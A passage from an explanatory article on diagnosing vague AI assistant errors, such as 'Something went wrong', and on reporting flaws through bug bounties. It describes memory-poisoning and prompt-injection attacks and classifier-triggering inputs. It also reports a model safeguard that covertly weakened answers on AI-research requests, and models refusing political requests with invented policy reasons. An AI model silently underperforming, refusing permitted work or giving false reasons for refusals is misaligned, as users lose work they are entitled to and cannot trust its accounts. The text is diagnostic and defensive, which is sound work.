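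Software can also check items before they enter the history. Zeyliger's *shelley* describes a change to the coding agent of the same name, which now shrinks large screenshots before adding them to the conversation. Previously, one such image could leave a conversation stuck. Shrinking may make small text illegible, but the user can usually take a closer screenshot.

Frichette advises operators to quarantine sessions with repeated refusals, setting the whole session aside until someone has dealt with it. This stops a program from resending the same failing request, but the user can't continue in the meantime, which may be what an attacker wanted. Quarantining only the faulty item does less damage. In April 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code to replace certain images it couldn't process with a text placeholder instead of crashing the session. Claude doesn't see the image, but the conversation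 continues.

To protect memory, Rehberger recommends that an assistant not call tools automatically once a chat contains text from an untrusted source, or at least ask the user first. He also recommends limiting how many memories it can save at once, since he planted dozens in one go. With a confirmation step, the user could have seen the false preference and rejected it before it affected another chat. But the user would also have to approve harmless entries, and people who see many such requests tend to stop reading them. Turning memory off avoids the problem entirely, but the user then has to repeat useful details, such as an allergy or a preferred language, in every new chat.

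## How can a user tell which part failed?

The error message often doesn't identify the cause, because an app may show the same words for an outage, a filter, a classifier, a length limit or a lost connection. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's "Something went wrong" as a general error that can come from its servers or from the user's setup. Google's Gemini app uses the same phrase. According to Google's *Incident affecting Gemini* (2026), application bugs and a shortage of database capacity caused the error between 4 and 8 May. In *Gemini Web App Fails for One Specific Google Account*, a user saw the same phrase because of a fault that apparently affected one account.

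A vague message can also lead people to try the wrong fix. For "There was an error generating a response", OpenAI suggests regenerating the answer, restarting the browser or device, turning off any VPN and trying another network. ChatGPT showed that message in 2024 when its name filter stopped an answer, and changing the browser or network would have made no difference. OpenAI's help page doesn't mention ChatGPT's own content filters as a possible cause of any error.

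Some messages let a user skip most of the tests that follow. The Claude app has separate warnings for the session limit and the weekly limit, as Anthropic explains, and most errors in Claude Code correspond to a numbered API error.

### Changing one thing at a time

The user should first copy the exact message and note the time, since a retry may erase both. The status page is a good next step because checking it takes seconds and changes nothing. After that, each test should change only one thing. If someone opens a new chat and removes an attachment in the same step, a successful answer doesn't show which change mattered.

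| Test | Result | What it supports | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the status page | It lists an incident | An outage | A separate fault in this chat |
| Check the status page | It lists nothing | Very little | A new, small or unlisted outage |
| Repeat the message | It works | A temporary fault or chance | An output filter that the new wording happened to avoid |
| Repeat the message several times | It always fails | A lasting cause | A long outage |
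| Send it in a new chat | It works | A fault in the old chat's history | Chance, or a different server |
| Remove attachments, then turn off memory | It works without one of them | That item plays a part | Whether its content, size or format is to blame |
| Shorten the input | It works | A length limit, or a trigger in the part removed | Which of the two |
| Try another model | It works | A fault in the first model or its safeguards | Which of the two |
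| Send it through the API | It works there but not in the app | A fault in the app or the account | A trigger in text that only the app adds |
| Try another account on the same device | Only one account fails | A fault tied to that account | A change that the provider has made for some accounts first |

The Gemini user did several of these tests. The error appeared in several browsers and on several devices, while other Google accounts worked on the same device and network. Google AI Studio, a site where developers try out Gemini models, worked with the affected account. The device, the network and the model are therefore unlikely causes, which leaves the Gemini app's handling of that account. A ChatGPT user in *Something seems to have gone wrong* also traced an error to one account by trying another on the same devices. Neither user could tell what was wrong with their account.

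Halving is the quickest way to find a trigger in a long text. The user sends each half separately, keeps the one that fails and divides it again. If a single paragraph is responsible, this finds it among 64 in six rounds. If both halves work, the cause is probably the total length or a combination of passages.

### An invented case

Nadia, who edits a gardening club's newsletter, uploads a 12-page issue to an assistant app and asks for a summary. After two sentences, the text disappears and the app shows "Something went wrong". The app, which a small company built using one of Anthropic's Claude models, shows this message whenever an answer doesn't finish.

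The status page lists no incident. Nadia repeats the request four times and it fails each time, so a dropped connection is unlikely. It also fails in a new chat with the same file, so the old conversation isn't the cause. It still fails with memory turned off. When she asks a question without the file, she gets an answer, so the app and her account work, and the file is the likely cause.

She then splits the newsletter in half. Pages 1 to 6 work but pages 7 to 12 fail, so she keeps halving the failing part until she reaches page 8, an article about poisonous garden plants. Page 8 fails by itself even though it is much shorter than the six pages that worked, so length isn't the cause. Another provider's model, also available in the app, summarises the page.

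At this point the cause could be the Claude model, a classifier attached to it, or a filter that the small company applies only to that model. Nadia's nephew, who has API access, sends the text of page 8 to the same model and gets the stop reason `refusal` with the category `bio`. This is good evidence that a safety classifier mistook the article for a dangerous request, but not quite proof, because the company could have its own filter that reacts to the same page.

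If the API had returned a normal summary, Nadia would have had reason to suspect the company's software instead, as testers did when they exposed ChatGPT's name filter. Whichever part failed, she can get her summary by using the other model or leaving out the article.

### What defeats the procedure

Nadia's case is easy because the failure happens every time. Suppose instead that a message fails 30% of the time. She removes an attachment and the message works, but it had a 70% chance of working anyway. If *p* is the failure rate and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row by luck is

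(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the message fails 30% of the time (*p* = 0.3), the user needs nine successes in a row after a change before the probability of getting them by chance falls below 5%. At the 65% failure rate of the subtraction prompts that broke DeepSeek-R1, three are enough. To estimate *p*, she should repeat the failing message several times before changing anything.

Some failures depend on how busy the service is. If a product's fallback model reaches its rate limit at midday, a user might get a refusal then and an answer to the same question in the evening.

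Comparing the app with the API can mislead a tester because the app adds a system prompt, saved memories and tool output to the visible message. If the trigger was in one of these, the API may work when the tester sends only the visible message. The same safeguard can also behave differently in the two places. Fallback is on by default in the Claude app but not in the API, so a tester could get an answer in the app and a refusal from the API, and wrongly conclude that their API program was broken.

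A cached web page can mislead the tester too, because the assistant may still read the old copy after the site's owner has removed a suspicious passage.

Providers often release a change to a few users first, so two people can send the same message on the same day and get different results. A repair can also reach some chats later than others. In *Error 1076 isn't gone, i need it gone asap*, a subscriber still had problems after Google had marked a worldwide Gemini outage as resolved, although existing chats that didn't involve role-play worked normally. A filter may have been reacting to the role-play, or the outage may have damaged some stored chats.

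The user can't see some triggers, such as faint writing in an image or half an emoji in a saved transcript. Retyping a message by hand removes any invisible characters, so if the copied text fails and the retyped text works every time, those characters are a likely cause. Retyping won't help if the trigger is in a web page that the assistant fetches.

Even the status page can be late. During the ten-hour ChatGPT fault of April 2024, OpenAI posted only one entry, which announced the fix. A user who checked the page during the night would probably have found nothing about the fault.

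### Why the chatbot's own explanation is poor evidence

Asking the assistant what went wrong is unreliable because the model can only use its training and the text in its context. When outside software stops an answer, it doesn't normally add a note to the context saying so. The model will still produce an explanation, because it continues text whether or not it has the facts.

When The New York Times asked about the Mayer block, ChatGPT said it wasn't sure, then added that it could normally mention any name that wasn't connected with "something harmful or private". OpenAI's own explanation also mentioned privacy, but this is weak evidence that the model had any information about the block, since privacy is an easy guess when the question is about a person's name. The reporters then pointed it to news articles about the professor called David Mayer, and it couldn't explain those either.

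A model's explanation of a refusal can be wrong even when the model itself wrote the refusal. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models on requests for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) reports that the models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of those about countries that don't.

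Some models refused requests, citing a general policy against criticising named world leaders, such as Xi Jinping, but would then write a critical flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles without mentioning the policy. As far as the Board could tell, no such policy existed. The Board concludes that the reasons models give are "not a reliable explanation for their behavior", and that their confident tone may mislead users.

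The Board used a small number of prompts and saw only the outputs, so it couldn't establish why the models refused. But a user who suspects that a stated rule is invented can still use the Board's comparison method by sending a parallel request that the rule should also cover.

An assistant can give useful evidence about what is in its context. A user can ask it to quote the first and last lines of an attachment and compare them with the original. If the last line is missing, the software may have cut the file short. If a coding assistant has access to its own logs, asking it to look up an error code there is better than asking it to remember one.

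### Fable 5's invisible safeguards

All these tests work only if the user notices that something has gone wrong. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, one of its safeguards gave no sign of this. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, a document about the model's safety, which said the safeguard would make Claude less effective on requests about frontier model development, such as building training systems or designing AI chips, without telling the user or switching to another model.

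The card listed three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the instructions the model reads. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a particular direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights that alter the model's behaviour. With any of these, the user gets a complete but worse answer and sees no error. Nothing in the card suggests that the stop reason would have looked unusual.

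A user could have compared Fable's answers with another model's, but a poor answer to a difficult research question can have many causes, so an engineer might have spent days looking for a mistake in their own code. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes the card's statement that Claude would "still respond helpfully" apart from this limit, but that offers little reassurance to users whose work falls under it.

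Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, warned that the limits would hold back AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

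This criticism concerned both the restriction and its secrecy, and Anthropic gave way only on the secrecy. On 10 June it apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusal entirely.

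Accounts of the first version already differ a little. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the original safeguard defaulted to a less capable model, but the wording Willison quotes rules that out. Anthropic replaced the passage on 11 June, according to the changelog of its *System Card* (2026).

### How much should an error reveal?

Anthropic's reason for hiding the safeguard was that people can probe one they can see. They can reword a blocked request and try again, learning more about where the boundary lies with each attempt. In the statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic argued that a visible safeguard has to be robust against this, which takes time. A hidden one could target a narrower set of requests, so the company could release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

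This argument is serious because the attack by Zhang and colleagues on safety classifiers shows how much attackers can learn from replies alone with an automated search. Visibility may also have made the product worse for honest users, because Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. By September, Anthropic counted this category among those with low volumes of false positives. That suggests any increase didn't last, although a low volume could also mean that few people send such requests.

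The argument is much stronger for silent weakening than for vague error messages. Someone probing a filter learns that a request failed whether the app shows "Something went wrong" or "A safety filter stopped this answer". They can repeat the request a few times to rule out an outage, then carry on. An ordinary user, who doesn't know that filters exist, restarts the browser. A vague message therefore hinders ordinary users much more than attackers.

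Silent weakening hides the result from attackers, but also from everyone the safeguard catches by mistake. Those users don't know that anything happened, so they can't rephrase the request, choose another model or complain. The provider also loses complaints it could have used to find its errors. For a product that people pay for and rely on, these harms outweigh the benefit, and Anthropic itself called its choice "the wrong tradeoff".

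An error message can give the type of cause without revealing the exact trigger. Anthropic's API now does roughly this by returning a broad category and a short explanation, but not the words that set off the classifier. Both fields can be empty when a refusal fits none of the named categories, which Anthropic describes as normal and permanent, so some developers will get no reason. The Oversight Board asks for more when law, company policy or government pressure affects an answer. It wants users to get a clear and specific notice, including which country's restriction applies.

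### Developers can miss failures too

A developer can see the stop reason, which most users can't. But monitoring software that counts only error codes will miss a classifier refusal, because the refusal arrives with the success code 200.

If a product handles 10,000 requests a day and 50 of them return an error, its error rate is 0.5%. If the provider then updates a classifier and it starts to refuse 800 of the others, the error rate stays at 0.5%, although another 8% of requests now go unanswered. The developer may not see the problem in the bill either. Anthropic doesn't charge for some refusals, but even those count towards the customer's rate limit, so the developer could reach that limit sooner than they would expect from the bill.

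Anthropic's documentation adds to the confusion. Its guide to stop reasons describes responses with a stop reason as successful and containing valid content. But a response refused before any output is empty, and elsewhere Anthropic tells developers to discard any text that came before a refusal.

Anthropic recommends tracking refusals as a separate signal. Developers should also count every other stop reason, because answers cut off at the length limit also arrive with the success code. Counting empty answers and answers from a fallback model helps too, because both can have a normal stop reason. A sudden rise in any of these counts is worth investigating, even if nobody has complained.

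### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

In August 2025, users began to report that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why the company took weeks to find the cause, even with full access to its own systems. The faults were in the serving software and did not involve crafted inputs, but they showed up in the text, so a user could easily have mistaken them for failures of the model.

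The first bug appeared on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a longer context window. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests between servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. A second bug, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or produced obvious errors in code. The third came from a change to how the software picked each token, and it sometimes excluded the most probable token.

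The first bug would have misled anyone who used the one-change procedure. Once a request had reached the wrong server, later messages in the exchange usually went there too. If a new chat happened to reach a correct server, the user would have blamed something in the old conversation. This sticky routing also meant that fewer people were affected at first, but they got bad answers repeatedly while everyone else saw nothing wrong. If each request had instead gone to the wrong server independently with a probability of 0.8%, about a third of users who sent 50 requests would have had at least one bad answer (1 − 0.992⁵⁰).

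Even Anthropic's own engineers found the third bug hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on which operations had run before it and whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

Anthropic's quality tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. The three bugs also had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. When complaints surged on 29 August, the engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine change.

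Anthropic opened its investigation only in late August, so for most of that month a user who checked the status page would have found no entry about quality. Anthropic's status entry, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the company had identified the causes and deployed mitigations by 12 September. Privacy rules had also slowed the search by restricting engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

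## Where can such a failure be reported, and who acts on it?

The easiest way to report a failed answer is the feedback button beneath it. Pressing the button can also give the provider's engineers access to a conversation that privacy rules would otherwise restrict. Such rules restricted engineers' access when Anthropic was looking for the faults in its serving systems in 2025.

Google wants users to send complaints about content through in-product feedback. Google (2023) was already sending copyright complaints about AI answers to a separate channel instead of its security programme. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain that in-product feedback records the model version and the user's context, which Google's staff need to diagnose the model's behaviour. They describe long-term training of the whole model as the remedy and don't promise a reply, so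 a user shouldn't expect anyone to repair one chat.

Customer support is the natural place to report a billing or account problem, but a report of a technical problem can stall there, as happened with Anthropic's HERMES.md bug. On a forum or public issue tracker, other people can repeat the test, as they did with OpenClaw, but nobody is obliged to answer.

A bug bounty pays outsiders who find security flaws and report them privately. Under its policy of 7 May 2026, Anthropic asks for one vulnerability per report, with steps to reproduce it and a working proof of concept. It promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and to try to keep the reporter informed. OpenAI (2025) aims for the same three days in its policy on assigning CVE numbers. Neither company sets a deadline for fixing the flaws.

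Both companies also run safety programmes for problems that aren't conventional security flaws. OpenAI (2026) opened one to the public on 25 March 2026. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* admits people by application and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. It seeks universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the safeguards on many subjects, the opposite problem from a classifier that blocks too much.

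The AI Incident Database collects published reports about any company's products. Its editors can't fix the products, and entries can give the wrong cause, as incident 855 did. But the database is useful because OpenAI generally doesn't assign CVE numbers to faults on its own servers, so a flaw in ChatGPT could otherwise appear and disappear without a public record.

### What the bounties cover

The table draws on the companies' own rules and two news reports. OpenAI's ban on denial-of-service attacks comes from Vumetric's *ChatGPT Security* (2023), and the scope of Google's program at its October 2025 launch comes from SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Companies revise these rules often, and the OpenAI ban is the oldest item in the table.

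| Company | Denial of service | Prompt injection | Unwanted refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security bounty prohibits attacks (April 2023); CVE policy covers flaws that affect availability (November 2025) | Safety bounty covers outside text that hijacks a user's agent into a harmful action or a data leak, in at least 50% of attempts (March 2026) | Not named; older security rules send problems with model responses to a feedback form |
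| Anthropic | Excluded from rewards, subject to Anthropic's discretion (May 2026) | Not named; problems with model content and responses are out of scope (May 2026) | Not named; the same exclusion probably applies |
| Google | Persistent denial of service is in scope (October 2025) | Out of scope as a content issue (October 2025) | Not named; probably a content issue for in-product feedback |

OpenAI's two positions on denial of service are compatible. A researcher who discovers that a certain file makes a server hang has found an availability flaw and can report it without sending the file many times.

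SecurityWeek reports that Google's reward programme excludes prompt injection, but the programme does cover attacks that alter a victim's account or persistently manipulate their AI environment. Prompt injection can do either, so the boundary is unclear. Google presumably judges a report by the damage, in which case an injection that only produces a strange answer would earn nothing.

### Do disruptive inputs fall between the programmes?

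Riley Goodside's image, with "David Mayer" in faint lettering, is a good test of bounty rules because it could end another person's chat without a flood of traffic. An older version of OpenAI's security bounty rules, from when the top reward was $20,000, excludes the content of prompts and responses unless there is a verifiable security impact. The newer safety bounty requires an agent to do something harmful or leak data, so an agent that only stops doesn't qualify.

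Under the remaining clause, OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Deleting a name from a blocklist is clearly a discrete step, but OpenAI would have to decide whether a lost chat is enough harm.

OpenAI would probably receive Johann Rehberger's report of a planted ChatGPT memory more favorably now than in 2024, when it closed the report as a model safety issue. ChatGPT saved a false preference on a stranger's instructions, which is arguably a harmful action by a hijacked agent. Rehberger would have to show that the attack worked at least half the time. The attack would fit Google's categories more easily, since the false memory affected every new chat.

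Anthropic's refusal test string is the hardest case to classify. The company had patched it by May 2026, but the same difficulty would arise if someone found a similar string today and hid it in a web page. Anthropic's bounty covers flaws in "infrastructure and code", and a classifier that always reacts to a fixed string looks like such a flaw. Anthropic could still exclude the report as denial of service, or as a problem with the model's responses. Under the rule that fits best, Anthropic can choose to pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation.

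The claim that these failures fall between programmes is largely right for OpenAI and Anthropic, but less so for Google. Staff may still read a report that doesn't qualify for a reward, and OpenAI's security and safety teams can pass submissions to each other. Users can report an ordinary mistaken refusal, with no attacker involved, through the feedback button, though a single report carries little weight there.

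The more serious problem is that model behaviour and faults in the surrounding software have separate reporting routes. A user who sees "Something went wrong" usually can't tell which of the two caused it, so they don't know where to report it. It would make more sense for the company to accept all reports in one place and sort them internally, because its staff can look at the logs.

### Why the exclusions exist

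Testing denial of service on a live product can hurt paying customers. Anthropic forbids researchers from disrupting its systems or "any customer user experience", and bans tools that generate a lot of traffic. This is reasonable for an attack like Fill and Squeeze, which researchers can study on their own machines, as Wang and colleagues did.

Companies also receive more reports than they can easily handle. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) attributes changes in Google's programmes to a wave of AI-generated reports, and notes that another scheme, the Internet Bug Bounty, had paused submissions. Anthropic reserves the right to close theoretical reports written by AI. Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium told SiliconANGLE (2023) that limiting what a programme covers often helps an organisation follow up on every bug,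 and that the organisation may still address excluded categories internally.

OpenAI's older rules give another reason for excluding model safety issues, that they aren't individual bugs someone can fix directly. The seahorse loop fits this description. A programmer can't edit a file to stop the model from treating the seahorse emoji as real, and the company might need new training data to change that behavior.

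None of this applies well to a single input that breaks a single session. The researcher can test it with two accounts of their own and a handful of messages. The fix may also be small. OpenAI unblocked "David Mayer" within about a week of the first public question, and Anthropic patched its test string. The rules against harming user experience don't specify whether deliberately breaking one's own chat counts, so a cautious researcher might not run the test.

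A narrower exclusion would solve most of this. Companies could keep banning floods of traffic but accept reports of any input that lets one person stop another's session, provided the researcher tested it only on their own accounts. Google comes close by including persistent denial of service. The word "persistent" clearly covers a poisoned memory, but it may not cover an image that ruins only the current chat.

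### A proposal for shared flaw reports

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) makes a broader proposal. Researchers would report flaws in AI systems on a standard form and follow agreed rules of engagement, so that companies could reproduce and sort the reports more easily. Providers would run disclosure programmes with a wide scope and a legal safe harbour, meaning a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Shared infrastructure would distribute each report to everyone it may affect.

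Reports need to be shared because several companies may offer the same model in their own products, as they did with DeepSeek-R1. Reporting its empty answers to DeepSeek would not by itself have informed Tencent. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, someone who finds a flaw in several AI services should report it to each organisation separately. That is a lot of unpaid work, and the finder may not know who else runs the affected model.

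The companies' 2026 rules contain parts of the proposal but don't mention it. OpenAI's safety bounty widened the range of flaws that outsiders can report for a reward. Anthropic offers a safe harbour, but it did so before Longpre and colleagues published, and it alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. It is also unclear whether the protection extends to tests of model responses, which the bounty excludes. OpenAI's older rules explicitly extended safe harbour to research on model issues. The companies still set their own evidence requirements, and their policies describe no common system for passing reports along.

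A wider scope would bring in more reports when programmes are already struggling with the current number. A standard form might help staff compare reports, but a language model can fill one in convincingly. Requiring an input that staff can run themselves is a better filter, because staff can't reproduce an invented flaw.

### What to put in a report

Anthropic's disclosure policy lists the minimum for a security flaw, including its type and severity, its location, the steps to reproduce it, and evidence such as screenshots or screen recordings. For a disruptive input, the following details are the most useful:

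- the time of the failure, with the time zone, and the exact error message;
- the product, its version, the device or browser, and the model if the app names it;
- the request ID, a code that identifies one API call, so that staff can find it in their logs;
- the smallest input that still fails;
- how many times the reporter tried it and how many times it failed;
- what happened in a new chat, and with memory and attachments removed.

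Nadia, the newsletter editor whose assistant failed on an article about poisonous plants, could write this:

> On 3 October at 14:10 (UK time), your web app began a summary, erased it and showed "Something went wrong". Page 8 of the attached newsletter triggers this on its own. It failed all five times I tried it, including once in a new chat with memory off. The other pages worked. The same text sent directly to the API returned the stop reason `refusal`, category `bio`.

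Nadia should first report the failure to the small company that built the app. Anthropic supplies the model but has no account for her, while the app's developer can look up the failed request and pass its ID on to Anthropic.

Counts are more useful than words like "often", especially under a rule such as OpenAI's 50% threshold for prompt injection. If an attack succeeds half the time and the researcher tries it ten times, the chance of fewer than five successes is about 38%, so a short test could easily make a qualifying attack appear to miss the threshold. For an attack that succeeds 65% of the time, the chance falls to about 9%.

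Sending only the smallest input that causes the failure saves the engineers work and protects the reporter's privacy, since the rest of the document may contain names or medical details. If the input includes invisible characters or half an emoji, pasting the shortened text into a web form may change them, so attaching the original file is safer.

### When the app erases the evidence

In the David Mayer case, a screenshot of the final error would have missed the most informative part, the partial answer that ChatGPT erased. If the whole message disappears, the feedback button may disappear too.

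A user who has seen the failure once can record the screen during the next attempt. Developers who use the API can save each piece of a streamed answer as it arrives, together with the stop reason. Both should do so before anyone edits the conversation or clears its history, because either change may destroy the only copy of the input that caused the failure.

### When a report spreads the trigger

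Publishing a trigger can disrupt people who come to read about it, as Anthropic's page about its test string did. A public issue tracker carries a similar risk because coding assistants read it. If a maintainer asks an assistant to summarise the week's bug reports and one contains a working trigger, the assistant may stop before reading the rest.

A reporter can avoid this by describing the failure in public and sending the exact input privately. But this makes it harder for strangers to confirm the fault, and their ability to do so was the main advantage of a public tracker.

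The bounties also restrict when researchers may publish. Anthropic asks them to reveal nothing until they have its written confirmation. Under its older rules, OpenAI aimed to authorise disclosure within 90 days. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* summarises the company's position as "we buy bugs, not silence", but researchers must give Google reasonable notice to qualify for a reward.

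Publicity can get a provider to act, as it apparently did in the David Mayer case. If users are triggering a failure by accident, quickly publishing its symptoms helps them more than it helps an attacker, because they learn that they haven't broken a rule or damaged their account. But if someone could plant the input in another person's files, the provider should get time to fix the failure before anyone publishes the exact text.
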